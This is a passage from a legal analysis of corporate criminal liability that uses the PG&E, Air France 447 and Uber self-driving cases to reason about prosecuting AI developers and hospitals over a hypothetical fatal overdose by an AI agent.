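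In *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit threw out the false claims verdict and ordered a new trial on that part of the case. The jury instruction had allowed jurors to find that the company knowingly made false claims even if nobody there knew about both the promise and the other work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. Quoting a 2003 decision of another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, the judges objected to "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" held by people who might never have spoken to each other. They said this created liability for "negligence or mistake by another name".

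The court gave two reasons for not following *Bank of New England*. First, it read that case as depending on the wrongful intent of particular employees, whereas here the combined knowledge alone was enough to prove the company's guilty state of mind. Second, the False Claims Act treats deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as forms of knowledge. If a company's structure had kept it from learning the truth, the government could still win by proving recklessness or deliberate ignorance. This reason depends on the wording of one civil statute. Where a criminal statute defines knowledge more narrowly, a company with badly divided information might escape liability altogether.

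Supporters of the doctrine worry that if a company were guilty only when one employee knew everything, it would benefit from keeping its departments apart. For this reason, the Fourth Circuit refused in the same 2003 case to require a single employee who knew all the facts, as Nyquist and colleagues note. The court reasoned that companies would otherwise set up separate offices that did nothing except sign certificates for the government.

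Solow, a defence lawyer who once ran the US Justice Department's environmental crimes section, replies in *What Does A Corporation Have to “Know” To Be Criminally Prosecuted?* that prosecutors can already deal with this trick. In his view, an employee who deliberately splits up information to avoid liability makes the company wilfully blind, and prosecutors can charge the company based on what that employee did. This works only if the split was deliberate. More often, departments lose touch with each other without anyone planning it, and only the company can fix that.

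Treating employees' combined knowledge as the company's still raises a problem of fairness, because someone who knows two facts has had a chance to connect them, but two employees in different buildings who each know one have not. Their combined knowledge shows that the company could have connected the facts, not that it did. Convicting on that basis seems fair only if prosecutors also prove something more, such as that managers ignored warnings or that the reporting system was so poor that nobody can have cared whether it worked. The jury in *Bank of New England* had to find something of that kind, but the jury in *Science Applications* did not have to.

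### San Bruno

On 9 September 2010, PG&E's gas pipeline Line 132 ruptured in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. The explosion killed eight people, injured 58 and levelled 38 homes, according to Courthouse News's reporting from the later trial. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, concluded that failings in PG&E's record-keeping, maintenance and pipeline assessments were a probable cause.

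Federal prosecutors could not charge PG&E with manslaughter, because the federal offence applies only in certain places, such as federal land and ships at sea. They instead charged it with "knowing and willful" breaches of pipeline safety rules and with obstructing the Board's investigation. *United States v. Pac. Gas & Elec. Co* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2016) sets out the charges, most of which concerned information. A pipeline operator must keep records of every repair and pressure test for as long as the pipe is in use. It must also gather data on the whole pipeline, use it to identify threats, and schedule the most dangerous sections for assessment first.

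PG&E's staff knew that its data was unreliable. At the trial, prosecutors showed the jury an engineer's email reporting "a ton of errors" in the database for Line 132 and two other lines, according to Courthouse News' *PG&E Knew Pipeline Data Was Flawed, Feds Say*.

The obstruction charge arose from a policy document under which PG&E treated a manufacturing defect as unstable only if the pressure in the pipe had exceeded its five-year maximum by 10 per cent. The safety rules contained no such allowance. PG&E gave the document to the investigators and later wrote to them that it was an unapproved draft. Prosecutors alleged that the staff who assessed pipelines had been following it, knowing that it broke the rules.

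The judge, Thelton Henderson, told the jury, "This case is not about the cause of the San Bruno explosion." Prosecutors therefore did not have to prove causation, one of the hardest parts of a homicide prosecution, by showing that better records would have saved the eight people who died. For the same reason, a conviction could not establish that PG&E was criminally responsible for their deaths.

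### Knowledge and wilfulness at the trial

Before the trial, PG&E asked Henderson to dismiss the safety charges. The prosecutor had told the grand jury that the company could break the rules wilfully through the actions of all its employees, even if no single person was guilty. PG&E's lawyer argued that prosecutors could not use collective knowledge to show specific intent.

Henderson refused in December 2015. Nyquist and colleagues explain that he found plenty of authority for adding up employees' knowledge to prove that a company acted "knowingly". On wilfulness, he held that the prosecutor had not asked the grand jury to combine innocent pieces of information. The grand jury could consider whether employees had known about a legal duty and disregarded it, and whether, taken together, this showed that the company had wilfully broken the rules. The test was also lenient towards the prosecution,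 because a judge can dismiss charges over a mistake in grand jury proceedings only if it prejudiced the defendant.

Lawyers disagree about what he then told the trial jury. Solow writes that the jury could base a finding of wilfulness on the company's legal duty. Law Journal Newsletters' *Utility Company Convicted for Regulatory Violations Based on Corporate Collective Knowledge* (2016) describes a conviction "without establishing the 'guilty mind' of any particular employee". But Nyquist and colleagues' account is better supported, because they cite the instruction itself, dated July 2016. It allowed the jury to find that PG&E acted wilfully only if a particular employee had done so. San Bruno is therefore weak authority for convicting a company whose employees were all innocent. However, the jury did not have to say which employee had acted wilfully, and prosecutors charged only PG&E.

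On 9 August 2016, after a five-and-a-half-week trial, the jury convicted PG&E of obstruction and of five of the 11 safety charges before it. The chief federal prosecutor in the Northern District of California blamed "the choices and priorities set at the top" and praised the employees in the field (U.S. Attorney's Office, *PG&E Found Guilty Of Obstruction Of An Agency Proceeding And Multiple Violations*). PG&E did not appeal, so no higher court reviewed Henderson's rulings.

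Henderson fined PG&E $3 million in January 2017, the statutory maximum of $500,000 for each of the six counts. Prosecutors had earlier sought a much larger fine under a law that allows up to twice what an offender gained or its victims lost. A pre-trial order cut the maximum they could seek from $1.13 billion to about $565 million (Insurance Journal, 2015), and they dropped the request while the jury was deliberating.

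Henderson also put PG&E on probation for five years under an outside monitor, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *PG&E Ordered To Develop Compliance And Ethics Program*. The monitor could inspect the company's records, and PG&E needed the monitor's approval for a new compliance programme. The company had to spend up to $3 million on newspaper and television advertisements about its crimes. Its staff had to do 10,000 hours of community service, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judgment in a Criminal Case* (2017) required senior personnel to do at least 2,000 of those hours. The judgment also barred PG&E from committing any other federal, state or local crime while on probation.

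### The Camp Fire plea

On 8 November 2018, less than two years into that probation, a worn metal hook broke on a nearly century-old PG&E transmission line in Butte County. The live cable it had been holding struck the tower, and the sparks started a fire in dry vegetation. The fire killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise.

Judge William Alsup had by then taken over the San Bruno case. In January 2019, he ordered PG&E to explain why he should not change the terms of its probation (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order to Show Cause*, 2019). In July, he ordered it to respond publicly to a Wall Street Journal report that the company had known for years that its lines could start wildfires.

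In June 2020, PG&E pleaded guilty in a California state court to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully causing a fire over the Camp Fire. Prosecutors left out one death, a suicide during the fire. Chief executive Bill Johnson entered the company's pleas, but he had joined PG&E after the fire, and prosecutors charged no executive. The fine was $3.48 million, the most the law allowed. This was roughly $41,000 for each death, and only slightly more in total than PG&E's fine for the six federal offences. PG&E already had felony convictions when the fire started, which is relevant to whether such convictions deter.

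Involuntary manslaughter was in one way easier to prove than the San Bruno offences, because in California it can rest on criminal negligence. Prosecutors did not need to show that anyone at PG&E knew the hook was about to break or intended to disobey a rule. PG&E also could not argue, as P&O had, that only a natural person can commit manslaughter, because a California appeal court had rejected that argument in 1983. Since PG&E pleaded guilty, no court had to decide the harder question of whether a jury could add together the failings of the many people who, over decades, had decided how often to inspect the ageing line and how much to spend on it.

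### Where prosecutors stand in 2026

The US Justice Department now discourages its prosecutors from relying on collective knowledge. According to Nyquist and colleagues, two senior officials said at a conference in December 2025 that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only if they also have enough evidence to charge an individual. One of them, Matthew Galeotti, then head of the criminal division, did not want to hold companies liable for knowledge scattered around an organisation, though he accepted there might be exceptions.

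This policy has a limited effect. Nyquist and colleagues conclude that courts have not yet used combined knowledge alone to prove criminal intent, so prosecutors are giving up an argument they would probably have lost. They also warn companies that a later administration could reverse the policy in time to prosecute conduct that occurred under this one, and that prosecutors may still treat a company's habit of keeping its departments apart as deliberate.

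State law matters more than federal law for a death caused by an AI agent, because states prosecute most American homicides. Massachusetts courts allow prosecutors to use collective knowledge for crimes that require only knowledge, but not for crimes of intent or recklessness. Manslaughter is a crime of recklessness in many states, so if those states followed Massachusetts, prosecutors couldn't use collective knowledge in the cases where it would help them most.

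### What an AI developer knows

An AI developer divides knowledge among its employees much as the bank did. Its safety evaluators may know that an agent sometimes ignores dose limits, while its release team knows only that the customer is a hospital. Under the doctrine, the developer counts as knowing both facts.

Whether the company is also to blame depends on why no one there knew both facts. If the release team never asked for test results, and managers knew this, a jury could reasonably find the company flagrantly indifferent. If the evaluators sent their report on time and one person overlooked it, the failure looks more like the honest mistake that the D.C. Circuit did not want to punish.

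The doctrine covers what employees know, but an AI developer may record much that no employee ever reads. A single agent can produce more log entries overnight than a person could read in a week. The nearest authority is *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 libel case. The newspaper had printed an advertisement containing errors that its own archive would have exposed. The Supreme Court held that the "mere presence of the stories in the files" did not show that the Times knew the advertisement was false, because the staff responsible for publishing it had to have that knowledge.

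Solow cites *Sullivan* to argue against collective knowledge in general. That applies the case too broadly, because the court set a high standard to protect free speech. His comparison works better for unread logs, whose contents employees don't know, just as they don't know what is in an archive of old articles.

Existing law gives prosecutors two ways round this problem. The judge in *Bank of New England* told the jury that it could infer that a defendant knew something if the defendant had consciously avoided learning it, which would cover a manager who told staff not to open the logs. A legislature can also require a company to collect and use information. PG&E had little to gain from arguing that it did not know what accurate records would have shown, because the offence was wilfully failing to keep and use them. If AI developers had a similar duty to review their fault logs, prosecutors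 would less often need to prove what a developer knew about a particular fault.

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, would go further. His article *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) builds on a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes addresses in a notebook and looks them up when he needs them. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so it is part of his mind, and he believes what is written there even before he looks. Their argument depends on Otto always having the notebook with him, being able to consult it easily and trusting what he finds.

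Diamantis argues that servers and automated systems can play the same part in a company's thinking, so the law should sometimes treat a company as knowing what is stored on its servers. Otherwise, he warns, companies will become harder to hold liable as they shift decisions from employees to algorithms. He has also proposed a way to treat an algorithm's acts as a company's own.

Otto's conditions help to decide which stored records count as a developer's knowledge. If release managers check a database of known faults before every launch, the database works like Otto's notebook, and the developer should count as knowing what is in it even if one manager forgot to look. The case for treating the developer as knowing what is in an archive of raw logs is weaker if nobody opens it.

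It is harder to say whether a company knows a fact that only an AI system has recorded. Many developers use one AI system to monitor another. Suppose a monitoring system flags every excessive dose, but nobody has arranged for the flags to reach a human. On Diamantis's theory, the developer probably knows about the doses, because it relies on the monitor to watch the agent. The argument is weaker if only the dosing agent has recorded, in the reasoning it writes out before acting, that a dose is over the limit, because few companies would rely on an agent for information about its own faults.

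One objection is that a company which counts as knowing whatever it stores has a reason to store less, and investigators would then lose the logs they need after a death. Another is that AI can now search a huge archive in minutes, so if being easy to consult were enough, a company would count as knowing almost everything it had ever recorded. Limiting the theory to systems that people rely on for the decision in question would largely answer both objections. The theory is still a proposal, and it would let prosecutors prove only knowledge. They would also have to prove recklessness or criminal negligence.

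### The overnight dose under collective knowledge

In the invented hospital case, an American court that accepted the doctrine could add up knowledge within each company. The developer would be treated as knowing that its agent sometimes exceeded dose limits, because the engineer who logged the fault knew, and that it was releasing the agent to treat patients, because the product manager knew. The hospital would be treated as knowing that no nurse was checking the agent and that the alarm was off, because the operations director knew one fact and the technician the other. It would not be treated as knowing about the agent's fault, because the engineer worked for a different company and the doctrine covers only what a company's own employees and legal agents learn while working for it. A prosecutor could add the engineer's knowledge to the hospital's only by showing that the developer had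 passed it on or perhaps, as in Canada, that the developer was acting as the hospital's representative. Diamantis's theory might offer another route if the AI agent had been recording its excessive doses in a hospital database that staff relied on. The developer therefore faces a greater legal risk than the hospital, although its combined knowledge would not be enough to convict it of manslaughter. A prosecutor would still need an employee who was reckless or criminally negligent, or a court willing to treat the release of a medical agent with an unread fault log as the company's own flagrant indifference.

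## Air France flight 447

The French case against Airbus and Air France over flight 447 depended on whether the companies' failings had caused the deaths, a question that neither prosecution of PG&E required a court to decide. The flight crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots had stalled the aircraft, but only after its autopilot disconnected and left them with a failure that nobody had properly trained them to handle. A trial court acquitted both companies in 2023 because it was not certain that their negligence had caused the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both of involuntary homicide, the French equivalent of manslaughter by negligence.

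### Four and a half minutes

The aircraft, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, measured its speed with pitot tubes, small probes that face into the oncoming air. Ice crystals blocked them in a storm over the ocean. The autopilot could not work without reliable speed readings, so it switched off, and alarms sounded in the cockpit. The pilots, now flying by hand, put the plane into a climb. It slowed until it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. The plane crashed four and a half minutes after the icing, according to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026).

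The aircraft's computers sent engineers on the ground coded messages with more detail about the failure than the cockpit display gave the pilots. According to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023), these messages were the only clue to the cause until searchers found the wreckage two years later. French accident investigators then concluded that the pilots responded clumsily to the iced sensors and did not react to the stall warnings.

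### How a company becomes guilty in France

Under article 121-2 of the French Penal Code, a company is guilty of an offence that one of its "organs or representatives" commits on its behalf. The law firm Soulier Avocats, in *Responsabilité pénale de la personne morale*, calls this liability "by ricochet" because it reaches the company through human beings. An official answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, lists the board, the chief executive and the general meeting of shareholders as examples of organs or representatives. Someone who runs the company without an official post can also count. Courts also accept a manager to whom the head of the company has validly delegated powers. An ordinary employee does not count, even if the crime benefits the company.

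The courts have changed how precisely a prosecutor must identify the organ. In January 2000 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, overturned a ruling against the state railway, SNCF, because it was too vague about who was at fault. The lower court had found that accidents at other sites should have prompted SNCF to act, and had blamed either SNCF "itself" or the staff who controlled its decisions. Soulier Avocats' *La nécessaire identification de l'organe ou du représentant* describes how the Cour de cassation later let judges presume that an organ or representative was responsible, then again required them to identify one. The English Court of Appeal had refused to allow a similar presumption after Southall. *Bulletin Joly Sociétés* (2026) records another ruling on the point in February 2026.

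A company's organ can be another company. The Cour de cassation (2022) ruled on a case in which a machine had injured a worker at a textile factory whose site director had no valid delegation of powers. The court upheld the conviction of the company that ran the factory, because that company's president was its Spanish parent, which was therefore its organ. But it overturned the parent's own conviction, because the factory company did not represent the parent. A foreign AI developer's French subsidiary could likewise be guilty through its parent if the parent were its president.

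So far this resembles the English identification doctrine. The main difference is how serious the senior person's fault must be. Under *Code pénal, article 121-3* (2017), ordinary negligence is not enough to convict an individual who only helped to create the situation that led to the harm, or did not take steps to prevent it. The prosecution must prove that they deliberately broke a specific safety rule, or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a particularly grave risk they could not have been unaware of. Parliament introduced this protection in July 2000, largely because of concern about mayors facing trial over accidents in their towns.

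The protection covers only human beings. In *Crim. 24 oct. 2000, n° 00-80.378*, the Cour de cassation held that a company is criminally liable for any unintentional fault of its organs or representatives that injures someone, even if the fault is too slight to convict the individual. A French company can therefore be convicted over a death when the director at fault has committed no crime, a result the English Court of Appeal had ruled out for manslaughter a few months earlier. Treating companies more strictly than individuals is defensible, because a court cannot imprison a company, and a company is usually better placed than any one manager to remove a danger that has built up over years. The rule makes French law harsher on companies than Britain's 2007 Act, which requires a gross breach.

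### The acquittal in 2023

Investigating judges dismissed the case in August 2019, but an appeal court revived it in May 2021. Only the two companies, Airbus and Air France, stood trial. When the hearings finished in December 2022, prosecutors said it was "impossible" to convict, according to Daily Sabah's *Airbus, Air France acquitted of manslaughter for Rio-Paris crash* (2023).

The trial court nevertheless found both companies negligent. Airbus had not replaced the models of pitot tube that seemed to freeze more often, withheld information from airlines, and failed to see the pattern in the incidents they reported. Its cockpit display left out details that the pilots could have used. Air France had been careless in passing a note about the sensors to its pilots.

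The court acquitted both companies because it wasn't certain that their failings had caused the crash. "A probable causal link isn't sufficient to characterize an offense," the judge, Sylvie Daunis, said. If Air France had reminded its pilots about the earlier incidents, they might have had a better chance of saving the aircraft, but nobody could be certain they would have saved it. The companies still had to pay compensation under civil law, and a lawyer for the families complained that the court had called the companies "responsible, but not guilty".

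An English court would have had the same difficulty, since even a 90 per cent chance of survival was not enough in *Broughton*. A prosecutor who blames a crash on a lack of training has to predict what a trained crew would have done, and few experts would be even 90 per cent confident in that prediction.

### The convictions in 2026

The prosecutors had asked for the acquittal, but they appealed ten days after the verdict. The new trial, at the Cour d'appel de Paris, ran from 29 September to 27 November 2025. The court's published list of findings, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), contains four faults by Airbus and two by Air France, all classed as negligence.

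Airbus had kept rating the loss of speed readings "major" when it should have rated it "hazardous". The higher rating would have let the European aviation regulator order changes to procedures and training, and made it possible to ground the aircraft. Airbus's "silences" and delays in telling airlines what it knew also held back decisions about training. It had not programmed the cockpit display to explain the failure in the first seconds, although the court thought it should have done so after the first incidents involving all three pitot tubes. It also had not introduced a stall recovery procedure before the crash. Flight 447 had reached a state the court called totally abnormal, with the air meeting the wings at up to 41.5 degrees and the speed below 60 knots, but experts said the crew could still have recovered the aircraft at 35,000 feet.

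Air France had not trained its pilots to deal with iced sensors at high altitude. Its lawyer told the court that it could have provided high-altitude training but "sincerely believed it was unnecessary" (quoted in Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash*, 2026). A sincere belief is not a defence to negligence, and the airline had good reason to reconsider because its own crews had repeatedly had the problem in 2008 and 2009. The court's second finding against Air France was that it had handled those crews' safety reports badly and had no working process for turning them into advice for other pilots.

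The two judgments list overlapping but different faults. The trial court faulted Airbus for failing to replace the pitot tubes, but the appeal court does not list this failure. Most of the faults the appeal court lists concern what the pilots had not learned, or could not see, when the autopilot disconnected. That made it easier to connect the companies' negligence to what the pilots did next.

The courts also seem to have disagreed about what had to be certain. The trial court looked for certainty that the companies' faults had led to the loss of the aircraft. The appeal court asked whether each fault had helped to create the situation that made the deaths possible, a test taken from article 121-3's description of people who cause harm indirectly. It found that each fault had made an "indirect but certain" contribution. An individual who causes harm indirectly is criminally liable only if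 the fault is more serious, but this requirement does not apply to companies.

On this approach, it matters less whether a trained crew would definitely have recovered the plane. The companies' choices certainly left these pilots unprepared, and it is hard to deny that this contributed to the crash. But the appeal court went further and said that a stall procedure or a better display *would have* allowed the crew to react correctly. The evidence for that is weaker, because although the aircraft was recoverable, frightened pilots with alarms sounding might still have failed to recover it.

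### The pilots' mistakes

Airbus argued that the pilots' errors alone had caused the crash and broke the causal chain between its own conduct and the deaths. The appeal court rejected this because it had already found that Airbus's faults contributed. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the trial court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred", meaning that the pilots' actions were a link in the chain that began with the companies' negligence.

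The court held that nobody had prepared the pilots well enough for an "extremely complex failure", though it did not rule out that they had made errors. Madec said that "nothing can be held against them". According to Dawn, the court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The convictions did not require sole responsibility, since French law allows several people's faults to contribute to one death. Even if a later court judged the pilots more harshly, the companies' negligence could still have been a cause.

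### The fine and the further appeal

The appeal court fined each company €225,000, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). That is less than €1,000 for each death. Some news reports wrongly gave €225,000 as the fine for each passenger, which would have cost each company almost €50 million. France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 a Paris court also fined the Spanish airline Swiftair €225,000, over a 2014 crash in the Sahel that killed 116 people.

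Both companies said they would appeal to the Cour de cassation, so the convictions are not final. Airbus, in *AF447 Flight* (2026), objects that the judgment contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and what prosecutors argued at both stages. Air France likewise says its criminal liability had already been "ruled out twice", according to Newswav's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. Those disagreements do not by themselves show that the appeal court made a legal error, and the Cour de cassation reviews points of law without retrying the facts. It could examine whether an "indirect but certain" contribution is enough here, or whether the appeal court properly identified an organ or representative of each company. It had not ruled by early December 2026.

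### From autopilots to AI agents

Airbus was comparable to an AI developer, Air France to a deployer, and the pilots to operators. The appeal court convicted both companies over the same deaths, each for its own failings, so neither could avoid liability by blaming the other. A developer that was slow to tell hospitals about a dangerous fault would resemble Airbus, while Air France's counterpart would be a hospital that ignored its own nurses' reports about an agent.

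The earlier incidents were essential to proving negligence because they showed both companies had reason to act before the crash. Developers collect similar evidence in test failures, complaints and near misses. The finding about Airbus's "major" rating is especially relevant to them because, under the appeal court's reasoning, underrating a danger can itself be the negligence that makes a company guilty. If a developer's staff label a dangerous fault as minor, its executives may never discuss it and a regulator may never hear of it.

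Deployers often rely on a person to take over when an agent fails. If that person has seconds to react, no explanation of the failure and no practice in handling it, a mistake is a foreseeable result of how the companies arranged the handover. Under English law, such a mistake probably would not break the causal chain. *Kennedy* concerned an informed adult's free choice to inject a drug, whereas a pilot who misreads an emergency has not chosen to crash. A company would have a better defence if it had trained the operator well and the operator had ignored a clear warning. Prosecutors sometimes charge only the operator, as they did in Arizona with the human monitor of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

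The comparison with an AI agent is limited because an autopilot follows fixed rules. Flight 447's autopilot disconnected when the speed readings became unreliable, as its designers had intended, so the courts could concentrate on what the people had done. An AI agent might carry on with bad data and never hand over control, and its developer might be unable to explain why. A prosecutor would then have to connect the company's negligence to the agent's own decision, a link that neither French court had to consider.

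Almost 17 years passed between the crash and the convictions. The A330 was still flying, so the judgment could matter to people who build and fly it. AI developers replace their models far more often than manufacturers replace aircraft. If a case about an AI agent took as long, the developer would have withdrawn the agent many years before the trial and might no longer exist.

### The overnight dose under French law

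In the invented hospital case, a French prosecutor would have a good chance of convicting both companies, because ordinary negligence by an organ or representative is enough. The developer's engineer is an ordinary employee, and the product manager represents the company only with validly delegated powers over releases. But the prosecutor could blame the chief executive or the board for never having anyone check fault logs before a release, much as Air France had failed to use its crews' reports. At the hospital, the operations director may well hold delegated powers, and removed the nurse without finding out whether the alarm worked. The technician's decision to switch off the alarm would not necessarily excuse either company, just as the pilots' mistakes did not excuse Airbus. Causation is easy to prove against the developer, since the agent would not have been treating the patient if the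 developer had held back its release. Against the hospital, the prosecutor would probably have to prove under the trial court's approach that a nurse would have caught the dose in time, while under the appeal court's approach it could be enough that removing the nurse certainly helped to leave the patient unprotected. The four individuals all caused the death indirectly at most, so convicting any of them would require a graver fault. The technician may be the most likely to be convicted, because someone who deliberately switches off a drug alarm can hardly claim to be unaware of the risk.

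## The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg

In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. She was the first person to die in a crash involving a self-driving test vehicle. American prosecutors cleared Uber and charged Rafaela Vasquez, the operator whom Uber paid to sit behind the wheel and take over if the software failed. French prosecutors, by contrast, tried two companies over flight 447 and no individuals. The fullest account of Herzberg's death is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

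### What the software detected

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, it was on its second lap of a test route in Tempe, travelling at about 45 miles per hour, the speed limit. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no pedestrian crossing.

The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It then classified each object and used the classification to predict where the object would go. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

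| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | unknown object | staying still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | staying still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and unknown object | alternating between the next lane and staying still |
| 2.6 | bicycle | staying still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
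| 1.5 | unknown object | staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using its record of where Herzberg had been, so it kept treating her as a new object even as she steadily crossed the road. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a marked crossing. It could predict such a path only for someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian.

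Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings. Uber trained operators to handle this on a closed course, using motorised dummies.

### Why the car did not brake

With 1.2 seconds left, hard braking could still have made the impact less severe. But Uber had capped the system's braking at about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked whether the danger was real, without warning the operator during the delay. Uber was worried that false alarms would otherwise make its cars brake violently.

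After the second passed, the system braked as hard as Uber allowed only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. Vasquez began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The car came with Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands from the two companies' systems.

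Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and had an interest in the result. But a British test centre, Thatcham Research, restaged the crash with a standard XC90 and a dummy, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

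The conflict between the two systems was a real engineering problem, but Uber solved it within nine months of the crash by changing its radars' frequency and working with Volvo on which system's commands would take priority.

### What Vasquez did, and what Uber failed to check

Vasquez's job was to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. According to records from a streaming service, her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. A camera inside the car recorded her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. Her final look down began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds.

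She told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Investigators' evidence contradicts this. The street was lit, nothing blocked the view, and four days later a police officer driving the same car at night could see a colleague standing in the road from 637 feet away. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

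Vasquez's lawyers later said she had been reading a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone resting on her knee, not watching the show, which was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, she was still not watching the road, but the distraction was part of her job and Uber would share more of the blame. No trial tested the claim. She had earlier told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but its data did not support this.

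Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record how the system behaved. It then gave both jobs to one person, partly to run more cars. Uber argued that a new tablet had made recording easier, but the operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use it, and no colleague was there to notice if she stopped paying attention.

Uber also knew little about how its operators behaved, because supervisors rarely watched recordings from the cameras inside its cars unless somebody reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used such recordings to catch 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed a recording of Vasquez, who had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a performance award.

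The Advanced Technologies Group had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations handled safety management but had no experience in it. Nobody had safety as their sole responsibility, as was also the case at the *Herald*'s ferry company.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone was distracting her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. It also described Vasquez's long distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency of people to pay less attention to a machine, and miss more of its failures, the more reliable it is. Uber therefore relied on human attention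 in conditions where it is known to fade.

### How the prosecution divided

The case first went to prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Herzberg died. They had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so they sent the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) explains. On 4 March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons. Since clearing Uber removed the conflict, she returned the case to Maricopa County and advised the police to get an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat could have seen.

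Different offices therefore decided whether to charge Uber and whether to charge Vasquez. Polk had the police evidence when she made her decision, but the NTSB didn't publish its findings until eight months later.

On 15 September 2020, Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. The offence typically carries up to three years in prison, according to the Shouse Law Group, a defence law firm. Road safety campaigners objected that the charge left out her employer and the car's designers, Streetsblog USA reported in *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020).

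On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer blamed Uber for sending her out without a second employee, said a crash was only a matter of time, and asked for six months of unsupervised probation. The judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Her conviction was a felony, but a court could reclassify it as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

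### Whether Arizona could have tried Uber

In *The Reckless Tolerance of Unsafe Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Stamp (2024) argues that Arizona should have prosecuted Uber for negligent homicide. She cites Uber's flawed technology, its "non-existent safety culture", and a history of support from Arizona's legislature and courts for convicting companies of this crime. She adds that Vasquez's plea ended the criminal courts' chance to examine Uber's part in the death.

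Arizona's definition of negligent homicide would have helped a prosecutor. The crime is causing a death with criminal negligence, which means failing to notice a serious risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. According to DM Cantor's *Negligent Homicide in Arizona*, the failure must be a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. A defendant in Arizona can therefore be guilty for failing to notice a danger, whereas English law, under *Rose*, protects a defendant who never made the check that would have revealed it.

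The state's attribution rule is also fairly wide. Under the Arizona Legislature's *13-305. Criminal liability of enterprises; definitions*, a company is guilty if its directors or a "high managerial agent" engaged in, authorised or "recklessly tolerated" the criminal conduct on its behalf. A high managerial agent is an officer or someone with similar authority over company policy. Under the reckless tolerance wording, which Stamp's title echoes, a company can be guilty because its executives knowingly put up with criminal conduct, even if they did not engage in it themselves.

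Arizona had already convicted a company under this rule. In 2001 an employee of Far West Water & Sewer and a subcontractor's employee died after breathing hydrogen sulphide in an underground sewage tank. A jury acquitted the company of manslaughter but convicted it of negligent homicide over its own employee's death. In *State v. Far West Water & Sewer Inc* (2010), the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction, rejecting the company's argument, similar to P&O's, that it was not a "person" who could commit the crime. The trial court imposed $1.77 million in fines and penalties for all the company's offences. Past Paper Hero's *State v. Far W. Water & Sewer, Inc* reports that the company's president and the supervisor of its sewage division could count as high managerial agents.

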